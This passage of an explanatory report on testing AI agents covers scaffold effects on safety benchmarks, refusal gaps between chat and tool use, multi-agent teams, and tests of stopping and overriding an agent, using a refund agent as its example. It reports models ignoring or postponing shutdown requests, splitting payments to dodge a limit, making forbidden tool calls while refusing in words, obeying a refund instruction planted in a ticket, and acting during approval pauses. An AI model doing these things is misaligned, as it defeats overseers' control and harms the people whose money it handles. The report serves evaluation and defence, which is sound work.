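| Critic | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

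Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat differences within 2 points as equivalent. ReAct and the critic met that standard. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Most of the decline in scores under map-reduce came from the benchmarks for bias and misconceptions, which use multiple-choice questions. Suppose a passage mentions two people and a stolen wallet, and the question is who took it. One of the options is that the passage does not make this clear. After the split, the copy of the model that handles one part may receive only "Who is more likely to have taken the wallet?", without the option of declining to choose. The final step does receive the options, but it has to choose among them using answers that were produced without them.

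Gringras checked this by recording what each copy received in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the copies that handled the parts. Gringras then added the options back and repeated 200 of the questions with five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The missing options seem to explain much of the loss for most models, but the added text also told the models to consider the options, which may have caused some of the recovery.

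A small change in how a scaffold passes on the question can greatly affect test scores. In the version of map-reduce from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, every copy of the model also receives the original question. On the same 50 bias questions with the same model, the score fell 4 points from direct use with LangChain's version and 28 points with the version that Gringras built. Saying that a system was tested with map-reduce therefore doesn't describe its configuration precisely enough.

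### What the average hides

On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold changed the average score by only 0.4 points, so a company that relied on the average would miss much larger changes in individual models. The share of answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Part of the reason may be how the models split the questions. Opus copied the user's political leaning, values or opinions into its sub-questions in half the cases, and Llama 4 did so in about a quarter. Across all five models in this comparison, 75% of answers were sycophantic when the sub-questions contained such details and 60% when they did not. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so further tests are needed to establish whether it is a cause.

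The critic also introduced a trade-off that its small average effect does not show. It raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on bias questions whose passage did not contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on those whose passage did. A refund agent with a similar critic might become better at withholding judgment on doubtful claims but worse at paying clear ones.

### A change in behaviour or a change in measurement

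A score can fall because the model behaves worse or because the test now measures something else. Gringras asked five models 220 questions, both with and without answer options, to see how much the form of a question matters.

| Subject | With options | Without options | Difference (points, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +20 |
| Avoiding misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +6 |
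| Avoiding bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +5 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9 |

These differences of roughly 5 to 20 points are as large as most of the scaffold effects, and they can change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus 4.6 when the questions listed answer options (57.1% against 42.1%), but less often when they did not (60.0% against 75.0%). The scoring method changed along with the format, since a program reads off a multiple-choice answer while another model judges a free-form one, and neither format gives a model's true rate.

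Separating a scaffold's effect on behaviour from its effect on measurement requires changing only the scaffold and keeping the question format and scoring the same. Gringras did this with a scaffold that gave the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. It scored 772 out of 1,100 when the questions included answer options, the same as direct use, and 837 when they did not, compared with 843 for direct use. Delegation did almost no harm on average when every copy saw the full question.

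Instructions inside the scaffold did change behaviour. In another experiment, three scaffolds made the same four calls to the model and differed only in how forcefully they told it to look for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points in every model. The most forceful version lowered accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. The models had started to answer "unknown" even when the passage gave the answer.

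This work's main weakness is that Gringras built the testing software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus's results, the loss from map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear. The scaffolds also had no tools that act on the outside world, so the experiments test only the models' answers, not their actions.

### The same request in chat and with tools

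Several research groups have tested whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses when it has the tools to carry it out. For example, a refund agent that receives a fraudulent request can issue the payment as well as reply to the message.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on the same harmful requests under increasingly agent-like conditions. The table shows how often three of the models refused.

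| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools available, but told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Across the eight models, refusal rates were between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points lower in tool use than in chat. Nearly all the chat scores were above 89%, so they were of little use in predicting which models would fall furthest. Instructions to act as an agent made little difference by themselves. Refusals began to fall when the models had tools available, even though they were told to reply in words. Part of the fall could come from scoring, because a judge model read the replies in the conditions without tools, while a program checked for the harmful tool call in the conditions with them.

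When models had tools, Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from the models' internal activity whether a request was harmful, but the signal had to be stronger than it did without tools before the models refused.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open models would act on harmful requests they had refused in chat once they had tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. It counted only the refused requests, so a model could not do badly just because it seldom refused anything. A program flagged forbidden calls, such as a payment whose approval field was empty. Between 10% and 52% of the refused requests led to a forbidden call once the model had tools. The wording of the requests differed slightly between the two settings, because the versions with tools mentioned the tools by name.

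Command R had the lowest rate, mainly because it made few tool calls. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was forbidden. A safety reminder in the instructions cut the rate from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 and from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3.

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave 11 models harmful questions about images, such as how to pick the pocket of a person in a photograph. Giving the models tools for zooming in, reading text, labelling objects and running code raised the rate at which they failed to refuse by 5.7 percentage points on average. The increase was 12.6 points for GLM-5V-Turbo and 2.3 for GPT-5.4. A fake zoom tool that returned the unchanged image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one, so using tools seems to matter more than what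 they return.

This gap may be so much smaller because the group included large commercial models and the tools only helped the model look at an image. The harm was still in the written answer, which the same judge scored in both conditions. A company should therefore not assume that a gap measured with one set of tools holds for an agent with different tools.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) ran the test closest to the refund agent in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They asked two older open models to transfer money under a policy that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting payments to get around the limit. In one example, a model refused in chat to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had a payment tool. Llama 3.1 never gave rule-breaking advice in chat, but with tools it broke or tried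 to break the rules in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was worded. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in chat, but in the results Mistral 7B gave rule-breaking advice there in up to 18% of cases.

### Refusing, judging and acting

A model can refuse a request in words and still carry out the forbidden action in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open models with tools that gave access to sensitive data. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but in 211 of them it had also made a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this happened in 7% of refusals. The study scored only the final reply, so some models may have made the call first and decided to refuse afterwards. The results show that a monitor for the refund agent has to check payments as well as messages,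 but they do not measure how well chat scores carry over to tool use, because the study had no separate chat test.

A model's judgement of an action is also a poor predictor of whether it will take that action. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of situations that differed in one fact, such as whether company policy allowed an upload. They asked six open models either to judge the proposed action or to continue the task. When GLM-4.7-Flash judged the actions, it rejected 59% of the unsafe ones and less than 1% of the safe ones. When it continued the task, it chose 98% of the unsafe actions and all of the safe ones, so the differing fact had almost no effect on its choices.

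The other models lost less of their caution, but all six responded less to the safety fact when acting than when judging. Presenting the next step as a checkpoint, where the model had to decide whether to go ahead, increased the fact's influence by 8 to 29 points. A company could build such a checkpoint into its agent, but would then have to test the agent with it in place.

### When several agents share the work

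Even a test of a complete agent may not predict what a team of such agents will do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

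No one could meet both the goal for catching sepsis and the goal for limiting cost. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of those cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 across all 100 patients. Each run therefore showed which goal the agents gave up.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's capability nor its result on one task predicted the gap on the other.

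Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Many agents treated the problem as outside their assignment. The differences in running, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence is weaker in the recommender task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

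Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification and to give one agent, the safety lead, authority to change any part of the program. With this remedy, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task and closed most of the gap on the recommender, though Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind. All the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, so the size of these gaps may not be typical.

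The agents in that study had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but shared a limited resource. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team | Effective remedy |
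|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | A lead, a stated priority order and an early decision on what to drop (97%) |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Instructions to book a same-day visit and to act on information from other callers (95%) |
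| Group order or booking | One user's explicit request honoured | About twice the team's rate | | A software check that blocks the order until the agent has read its messages |

No remedy worked everywhere. A lead helped with the computing budget, but allowing only a lead to place group orders was hardly better than rerunning the failed cases (47% against 46% success). In those cases, the other agents had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often paid before the request reached its working context. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed cases.

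Some teams did about as well as a coordinator. At the clinic, when each patient explained everything in one call, GPT-5.6-terra succeeded in 89.6% of cases as a team and 89.9% as a coordinator. Letting Opus 5 agents message each other lowered their teams' success rate from 81.0% to 69.5%. Without messaging, they could still share information through the patient notes and the calendar.

### Why agent runs are hard to score

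All these comparisons depend on someone deciding which runs were safe. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how national AI safety institutes and government offices, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, worked on this problem together. In one part, they gave two agents tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Their main aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rank the models.

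The same behaviour can pass in one task and fail in another. If a user asks a refund agent to help with fraud, only an outright refusal passes. If an honest customer's email contains a hidden instruction to send money elsewhere, the agent must ignore the instruction, but it fails if it refuses to deal with the customer at all. If a request is ambiguous, the agent may pass by asking which order the customer means. A program that only counts refusals would get many of these cases wrong.

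An agent's competence also complicates the scoring. An agent that cannot work out how to use the payment tool does no harm, but nobody knows what it would have done if it could. The institutes marked such cases "not applicable" when they could not classify them, though they counted an inability to use the tools as a failure in ambiguous tasks. A low pass rate can therefore reflect poor tool use as well as unsafe behaviour.

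The institutes also had to rebuild the tests. For tasks taken from chat benchmarks, they turned questions such as "How can I do this?" into instructions to do it. They wrote simulated tools by hand because tools simulated by a language model gave different outputs from run to run.

Two models and human annotators then judged each full trajectory, from the task through every tool call to the final reply. The institutes counted a disagreement only when a model and a human differed on pass or fail. If a model labelled a fraud as completed and a human labelled it as stopped halfway, that counted as agreement, because both outcomes are failures. The difference matters to a company that wants to know how much money left the account. The annotators could also see the models' verdicts, which may have raised agreement above what independent judges would have reached.

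The choice of scorer can greatly affect a study's findings. In Gringras's study, replacing the judge model with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings.

### What a model-level score can support

Engineers of self-driving cars faced a similar problem before language-model agents existed. Haq and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of testing neural networks that steer a car. In offline tests, the network predicts steering angles for recorded images. In closed-loop tests, it steers a simulated car. Large offline errors always led to serious safety violations in the closed loop, but the offline tests missed many other violations, so a good offline result was much weaker evidence of how the car would drive.

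For language models, a poor test score is a useful but less dependable warning, since Llama 4's poor score on sycophancy improved inside a scaffold. The refund company can still use model-level tests to screen candidates. If one model helps with obvious fraud in chat and another refuses, it makes sense to start with the second. The tests are easy enough to repeat for every new version, and they reveal weaknesses to look for in the finished agent. If a model gives in to a user's opinions in chat, the company has good reason to test whether insistent customers can talk the agent into a refund.

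A good score is much weaker evidence, and a model may get one by behaving unusually well when it recognises a test. Combining several benchmarks into one score does not solve the problem. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a composite at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to base a release decision on.

Model-level scores cannot show whether an untested configuration is safe, so the company has to run the assembled agent with its real tools, instructions and limits, and score what the agent does with the money. If the company later adds a critic or a second agent, it needs to repeat those tests because the configuration has changed.

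## How can it be tested that an AI system can be stopped, overridden or redirected?

In a controllability test, a controller stops, overrides or redirects the assembled refund agent partway through a run, and a tester records what changes. A run without intervention shows what the agent does with customers' money when nobody interferes.

### A stop test from start to finish

The company claims that a stop command brings the agent to a safe state within ten seconds. One trial of that claim has six steps.

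1. *Fix the configuration.* The tester records the exact version of every part listed in the claim. The agent works with a test copy of the payment service, which keeps its own record of payments.
2. *Bring the system into a chosen state.* An idle agent is easy to stop. Harder states include 200 open requests, a refund that is waiting for approval, and the moment between a payment and its log entry.
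3. *Issue the intervention.* The tester uses the supervisor's own screen and account, and starts the clock when the command leaves the supervisor's hand.
4. *Observe the effect.* The tester notes when the payment service accepts its last payment. A message from the agent that it has stopped doesn't settle this.
5. *Look for leftover activity.* The tester waits longer than the longest delay in the system and watches for queued orders, automatic retries, scheduled jobs, other copies of the agent and tasks it has delegated.
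6. *Check recovery and the log.* After a restart, the agent must not pay anyone twice or resume without permission. The tester then compares its log with the payment service's record.

The second step can take some engineering. ISO/IEC recommend that a system's states last long enough to test, be observable by qualified people, and be reachable through defined operations. The gap between a payment and its log entry may last only milliseconds, so the tester needs a payment service that can delay its reply on command.

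### What happens after the software reports a stop

Most developers build agents on a framework, a ready-made toolkit that includes controls for approval, cancellation and time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six widely used frameworks. Each test was a tiny workflow without a language model, so any failure came from the framework. Khan defined violations in advance and recorded exactly when each action took place.

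| Control | What an operator expects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No action that needs approval happens during the pause | Violated in all five frameworks that ask before acting |
| Rejection | A rejected action never happens | Violated in the same five |
| Resumption | Each action happens at most once | Two of the five tested repeated an action |
| Cancellation | Nothing further happens once the operator sees the cancellation | All six let an action through afterwards in at least one arrangement |
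| Time limit | Nothing further happens after the reported timeout | Three of the six let an action through afterwards |

The approval failures occur when actions run in parallel. If a model issues two actions in the same step, the framework pauses only the branch that contains the approval request. The other branch finishes before the approver can answer, so a faster approver would not help.

Khan then connected four language models to one of the frameworks and gave them three tasks likely to produce such parallel requests. The framework carried out an action during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including 133 of 300 with GPT-4o and none of 300 with a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model requested the parallel actions, the framework carried out the one that should have waited. This follows almost directly from how Khan set up the workflow, so the frequency of such requests is more informative.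 Models may make them much less often in ordinary work. In 71 batches of tool calls from a customer-service benchmark that Khan had not written, no model combined an action needing approval with a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches.

An attacker can make an AI system more likely to act while it is waiting for a human's decision. Khan planted an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, and GPT-4o followed it in 95 of 100 runs. Three other models did so in 19, 7 and 0 runs. In all 121 cases, the refund went out while the system was waiting for a human's decision.

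Khan's remedy is a separate program that must allow every action before it reaches the outside world. In the same 1,200 runs, it blocked every unapproved action. The program can only block actions that are sent to it, so a refund tool that contacts the payment service directly would bypass it.

### Checking for leftover activity

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why several common signs of a successful stop are not sufficient evidence of one. An acknowledged cancellation shows that some part of the system received the request. The end of a process shows that one program has ended, and a revoked access token shows that its issuer no longer accepts that token. None of these shows whether a payment order that entered another company's queue a second before the stop was also cancelled.

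The design has two parts. A "cut" prevents the agent from obtaining new permissions under the old authority. A "fence" makes the service that carries out an action check, when it does so, whether the authority still holds. In tests, an already scheduled action went through after a cancellation alone and after a cut alone. With both a cut and a fence, the service rejected that action, as well as late actions after a restart and from an old process that was still running. The tests used no real outside providers, so they support the design's logic more than its performance in a company's network.

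A stop can also interrupt work that should continue. For example, if one worker program handles refunds for one department and exchanges for another, shutting down the whole program to end the refunds would also interrupt legitimate exchanges. The tester should therefore check that unrelated work continues after a stop.

Zhu and Wang allow three results: the old authority can cause no further action, it still can, or the evidence does not show which. An inconclusive result never counts as a success just because a timeout has passed. If the payment service offers no way to see or reject queued orders, the refund company may have to record "cannot tell" after every trial. That counts against the company's claim, since ISO/IEC TS 8200 classes uncertain states as unsafe.

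### Interventions other than a full stop

Stopping the whole agent is often a poor response to a small problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to provide a range of interventions, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating or ending it, as well as a way to redirect it without ending the whole workflow. Each of these interventions needs to be tested separately.

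| Intervention | Trial with the refund agent | The trial succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause the agent for ten minutes at a busy time | No payment goes out during the pause, and each request resumes once |
| Override | Reject a refund that the agent has proposed | The refund never goes out, even as two smaller payments |
| Restriction | Lower the payment limit from $500 to $100 during a run | The new limit also applies to payments the agent had already planned |
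| Redirection | Move the agent from refunds to delivery questions | Refund work ends cleanly and the new work begins |
| Rollback | Reverse the last 20 payments | The money returns, or the system lists every payment it could not recover |
| Transfer of control | Hand payment approval from software to the supervisor and back | Someone or something with authority checks every payment throughout |

Rollback is the hardest to guarantee, because a customer may already have withdrawn the money and a sent email cannot be taken back. The Singapore document gives responsibility for reversing an agent's effects, where necessary, to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs. A company that rents its agent from a supplier should therefore establish before the trial which of them can reverse a payment.

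ISO/IEC TS 8200 calls for functional and non-functional testing of controllability. In software engineering, functional tests check what a system does, such as whether a rejected refund stays unpaid. Non-functional tests measure how well it does this, including its speed, behaviour under load and use of resources. The specification also counts side effects among the downsides of control. A stop that takes two seconds and loses 200 customers' requests would pass a functional test, but a supervisor who knows about the losses may hesitate to use it.

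The trials should also cover people who lack the authority to intervene. *The Law of Stop* (2026) separates the technical means of interrupting a system from the question of who may interrupt it, under what conditions and against whose objection. For the refund agent, the tester can try the stop command from the accounts of a customer, a junior employee and the supervisor on duty at night. The command should work only from authorized accounts, which must include the night supervisor's.

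### The time budget for a stop

A stop control can work perfectly and still act too late. An intervention arrives in time only if four periods together take less time than the harm:

*detection + decision + transfer + effect < time until serious harm*

Detection is the time from the first bad action to the alarm, and decision is the time from the alarm until a person chooses to intervene. Transfer is the time needed to take the relevant power away from the agent, and effect is the time until the last harmful action ends.

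Suppose a fault makes the refund agent send out 40 wrong payments a minute.

| Step | Time | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the problem | 30 seconds | 20 |
| The supervisor decides to stop the agent | 90 seconds | 60 |
| The system revokes the agent's access to payments | 10 seconds | About 7 |
| The queue of accepted orders drains | 20 seconds | About 13 |
| Total | 150 seconds | 100 |

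At $500 a payment, the company loses up to $50,000. The stop also misses the company's ten-second limit, because revoking access and draining the queue take 30 seconds after the supervisor's command. But meeting that limit would prevent only about 13 of the 100 payments, because the supervisor's decision takes most of the time.

The company can also work backwards from a loss it can bear. If losing more than $20,000 would be serious, the agent may make at most 40 wrong payments, which take one minute. Improving the stop button cannot meet that limit while the decision alone takes 90 seconds. If the monitor suspends payments itself and calls the supervisor afterwards, the total time falls to 60 seconds, which only just meets the limit. If the payment service also rejects queued orders as soon as the agent loses access, the time falls to 40 seconds, or about 27 payments. However, every false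 alarm then interrupts refunds to honest customers.

The four times should be measured during complete interventions. Adding up the average time of each step can underestimate the total on a bad day, when heavy traffic delays the alarm, distracts the supervisor and lengthens the queue all at once. Detection time also depends on the fault. A monitor that takes up to 30 seconds to detect a fault causing 40 wrong payments a minute may take hours to detect a fault that affects one payment in every 50.

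### Breaking things on purpose

People usually need to intervene when something else has already gone wrong. *Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault during a test to see whether the system still behaves as required. For the refund agent, the whole stop test is worth repeating under each of four faults.

To test a *lost connection*, the tester cuts the link between the supervisor and the agent and then issues the stop command. The command can't arrive, so the system needs some other way to become safe. One solution is a payment permission that expires unless the controller keeps renewing it. If the permission lasts 30 seconds, the agent can make about 20 more payments at the rate above, and the tester can check that none are made after it expires.

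To simulate a *failed monitor*, the tester shuts the monitor down in one trial and, in the next, freezes it so that the screen keeps showing the last normal reading. The frozen monitor is the harder test because nothing looks wrong. A good design raises an alarm when new readings stop arriving.

The test under *heavy load*, with the full 200 requests open and a slow payment service, shows whether the stop command has to wait behind ordinary work. In the *absent operator* test, nobody answers the alarm, and the system should then call a second person or suspend payments after a fixed time. The tester should also combine faults, since the same network problem could cause wrong refunds and block the command to stop them.

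Smaller faults inside the software matter too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests that cut off a model's reply halfway, or kill the program after the second of three tool results and check which results survived. One danger is that the software handles an error internally and records it as "completed", so the log looks normal.

Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to a harness Joshi had designed. The harness met 11 items, failed 14, and was not tested on the other five. It failed the item on stopping, although it had passed an earlier test of the central requirement that no new tool run or model request begins after a stop. Joshi was the only grader, so the passes are weak evidence, but the failures are more credible because a builder has little reason to report false ones.

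### EmbodiedGovBench

EmbodiedGovBench, a robot benchmark by Qin and colleagues, combines fault injection with human intervention. Its seven dimensions are unauthorised use of capabilities, changing conditions during a run, recovery, policies that must hold in new settings, upgrades, human override and complete records. The experiment used 125 scenarios in simulated homes, 25 for each of five dimensions. It did not test new settings or records separately.

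In each scenario, the software introduced a disturbance, such as a weakened sensor, a failed grasp or a new version of a capability halfway through the task. In the override scenarios, a simulated supervisor ordered the robot to stop, change its task or end a chain of actions. A program then checked the record of each run against rules fixed in advance. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no response could satisfy every rule, for example because two policies contradicted each other.

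Qin and colleagues compared four simplified robot planners.

| Planner | Overrides detected | Overrides obeyed | Tasks completed in override scenarios | Tasks completed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions by how feasible they seem | 0% | 0% | 100% | 89.6% |
| Considers only task success | 0% | 0% | 100% | 89.6% |
| Same task-success planner with a governance filter | 100% | 100% | 52% | 69.6% |
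| Writes code to control the robot | 56% | 40% | 92% | 88.0% |

Three of the planners scored almost the same on task success, but two of them never responded to the supervisor. On the benchmark's combined governance score, which runs from 0 to 1, the planner with the filter scored 0.94 and the others scored between 0.58 and 0.72.

The filter seems to lower task success by 20 percentage points, but nearly half of that drop comes from the override scenarios. Some of those overrides were orders to stop, and a robot that obeys them will leave its task unfinished. Counting these unfinished tasks as failures overstates how much the filter reduces performance.

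Response delay is meaningful only alongside the share of commands that took effect. The two planners that ignored every override recorded a delay of zero, a better score than that of the planner that obeyed them all. All four planners also scored almost perfectly on recovery, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery scenarios were too easy to distinguish between them.

The experiment shows that the benchmark can distinguish systems with different control mechanisms, but it is weaker evidence that such filters work in general. Qin and colleagues gave one planner the checks that the benchmark looks for, while the planner it was built on had no way to detect an override, so the experiment's design largely determined the difference between 0% and 100%. They also say that nobody has yet shown that high scores predict better results in real use.

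### When stopping depends on the model

A *cooperative stop* asks the model to stop and relies on it to comply. An *enforced stop* removes the agent's ability to act, for example by ending its program or withdrawing its access to payments, whatever the model does next.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, compared models' own compliance with a halt notice against enforcement by an outside program, using the same simulated task. Six models from four companies received the notice while working with tools. When the models decided whether to stop, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those 28. The outside program checked every tool result for the notice and ended the run when it found one. It stopped all 120 runs with a notice and none of the 60 runs without one.

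Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the program's design. The trials show that the program worked with six real models, but unlike the result of 28 of 120, they do not estimate a tendency.

An earlier experiment in the same work showed that models can notice a request to stop without obeying it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were checking the health of a server when a halt notice arrived. They mentioned the notice in none of 20 runs when it appeared in the output of a command, and in all 20 when it appeared as a message in the conversation. They did not stop in either case, and typically finished the remaining checks. A test that counted acknowledgement as success would therefore have passed the models in every run where the notice appeared as a message.

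Newer models comply with requests to stop far more often than older ones, according to *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers inserted a request to stop at different points in recorded agent sessions and observed how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

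These averages combine models with very different failure rates. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of cases and Claude Fable 5 in none. In an earlier set of tests without the signature check, the rates were 47.5% and 23.0% respectively. Even the lowest of the three averages, 0.8%, is eight times the failure rate the refund company claims.

Some failures may be due more to the response format than to resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. The researchers did not execute the models' commands on the two benchmarks, so those results show what a model tried to do next, not what would have happened in a running system.

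A test of cooperative stopping needs false requests as well as genuine ones, because any customer could shut down a refund agent that obeyed every message resembling a stop command. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised stop requests in files and query results that the agents read, without offering the signature check. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, and Qwen stopped for none.

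### What ControlBench measures

Li and colleagues use the ControlBench benchmark to argue more broadly that aligned models are not necessarily controllable. It contains 900 tasks in six categories, such as evading company rules, tampering with trusted software and gathering information about internal systems. Each task has a goal, a restriction and a way to tell whether the agent broke the restriction. They ran the tasks on an OpenClaw agent with GPT-5.2, and call the share of violations a "failure-to-yield" rate.

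| Arrangement | Failure to yield |
|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 63% |
| Publicly available safety skills | 58% |
| Automatically selected safety skills | 59% |

The result suggests that adding more instructions is unlikely to control this agent. For information gathering, the rate stayed at 90% or above in all three arrangements.

It shows much less about whether someone could stop the agent. The skills are written directions, such as a rule against archiving sensitive folders. The automatic version adds them to a file of instructions that the model reads at the start. They work only if the model follows them. The version with publicly available skills also included a component called "safe-exec", but Li and colleagues do not explain whether it could block a command by itself. They state that none of their arrangements guaranteed a binding stop.

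ControlBench is also scored differently from a stop test. The restriction was part of the task, and another AI model read the full record and judged whether the agent's behaviour was harmful. Scoring did not require anyone to press a stop control during a run and record when the agent took its last action. A ControlBench result therefore does not show whether an agent would halt at once when a supervisor withdraws its access, or whether the stop control works.

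Even the small benefit of the skills is uncertain. Runs without them had a limit of 900 seconds and up to eight retries, while runs with them had 600 seconds and five retries, and the two groups ran in different computing environments. Any of these differences could account for part of a gap of four or five points.

Li and colleagues use the results to argue for controls that software enforces throughout a run. Their experiment supports the claim that instructions were insufficient, but it did not test these controls. They could test them by repeating the tasks, having an external program withdraw the agent's tools at a chosen moment, and counting the actions that still took effect.

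### The evidence each kind of stop needs

| | Cooperative stop | Enforced stop |
|---|---|---|
| What it relies on | The model notices, believes and obeys the request | Every route to a payment passes through a control that the agent cannot change |
| Main tests | Genuine and false requests, in varied wording, at many points in many tasks | Attempts to pay by every available route after the stop, with faults and queued work |
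| What the results support | A compliance rate for one model under stated conditions | A claim about the mechanism, as long as no route goes around it |
| When to repeat them | After a change to the model, its instructions or its tasks | After a change to tools, permissions, queues or outside services |

The company needs many trials to test a cooperative stop, because the same model may obey one request and ignore the next. Testing an enforced stop requires a complete list of the ways an agent can cause a payment, since a thousand successful trials through the main payment tool would not show that the agent can also issue gift vouchers through another service.

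The tester can replace the language model with a short script that ignores every request to stop and keeps trying to pay. This is faster than waiting for a real model to misbehave, and it tests the cut-off under conditions that a well-behaved model might never produce. Some trials with the real model are still necessary, because it may use the tools in ways the script's author did not foresee.

A company may want to be able both to ask an agent to stop and to cut it off. A cooperative model can finish the current log entry and report what it was doing, while an abrupt cut-off may leave a payment half finished. The supervisor's command could therefore give the agent two seconds to finish safely, then withdraw its access whether or not it has finished. The company has to test the withdrawal with the request switched off. Otherwise, a cooperative model will stop when asked in every trial, and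 nobody will find out whether the cut-off works.

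## Does human supervision work when it is tested as part of the system?

In a stop test, the tester chooses when to press the button, but in ordinary work a supervisor with other things to do has to make that choice. In the example of the faulty refund agent, the supervisor's decision took 90 of the 150 seconds. The human approver makes a similar decision about each refund above $500, and is the last safeguard before the money leaves. If the company relies on the approver, it needs to know what share of bad refunds they stop, as it does for the fraud filter.

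### From a bad refund to a rejected one

To stop a bad refund, the approver has to complete five steps.

| Step | How it can fail | What a tester can record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | After 60 routine requests, the approver misses that this refund goes to a new bank account | Share of bad requests that the approver questions |
| Understanding | The screen shows "$780, policy check passed" but not last week's refund for the same order | Whether the approver can say what is wrong |
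| Deciding | The approver suspects fraud but has to clear 40 cases an hour | Share of recognised problems that the approver rejects |
| Having the authority | The approver can reject one refund but can't suspend the agent, which proposes it again under a new case number | Which commands work from the approver's own account |
| Acting in time | The software approves any request that nobody answers within 15 minutes | Time from the request until the rejection takes effect |

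Each step's success rate should cover only the cases that passed the previous step. If each of the five steps has a 90% success rate, the approver stops 59% of bad refunds (0.9⁵). Measuring the steps separately also shows which one to fix. Training will not help an approver whose screen hides the earlier refund, and neither training nor a better screen will help one who lacks the authority to act.

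### Where reviewers lose an error

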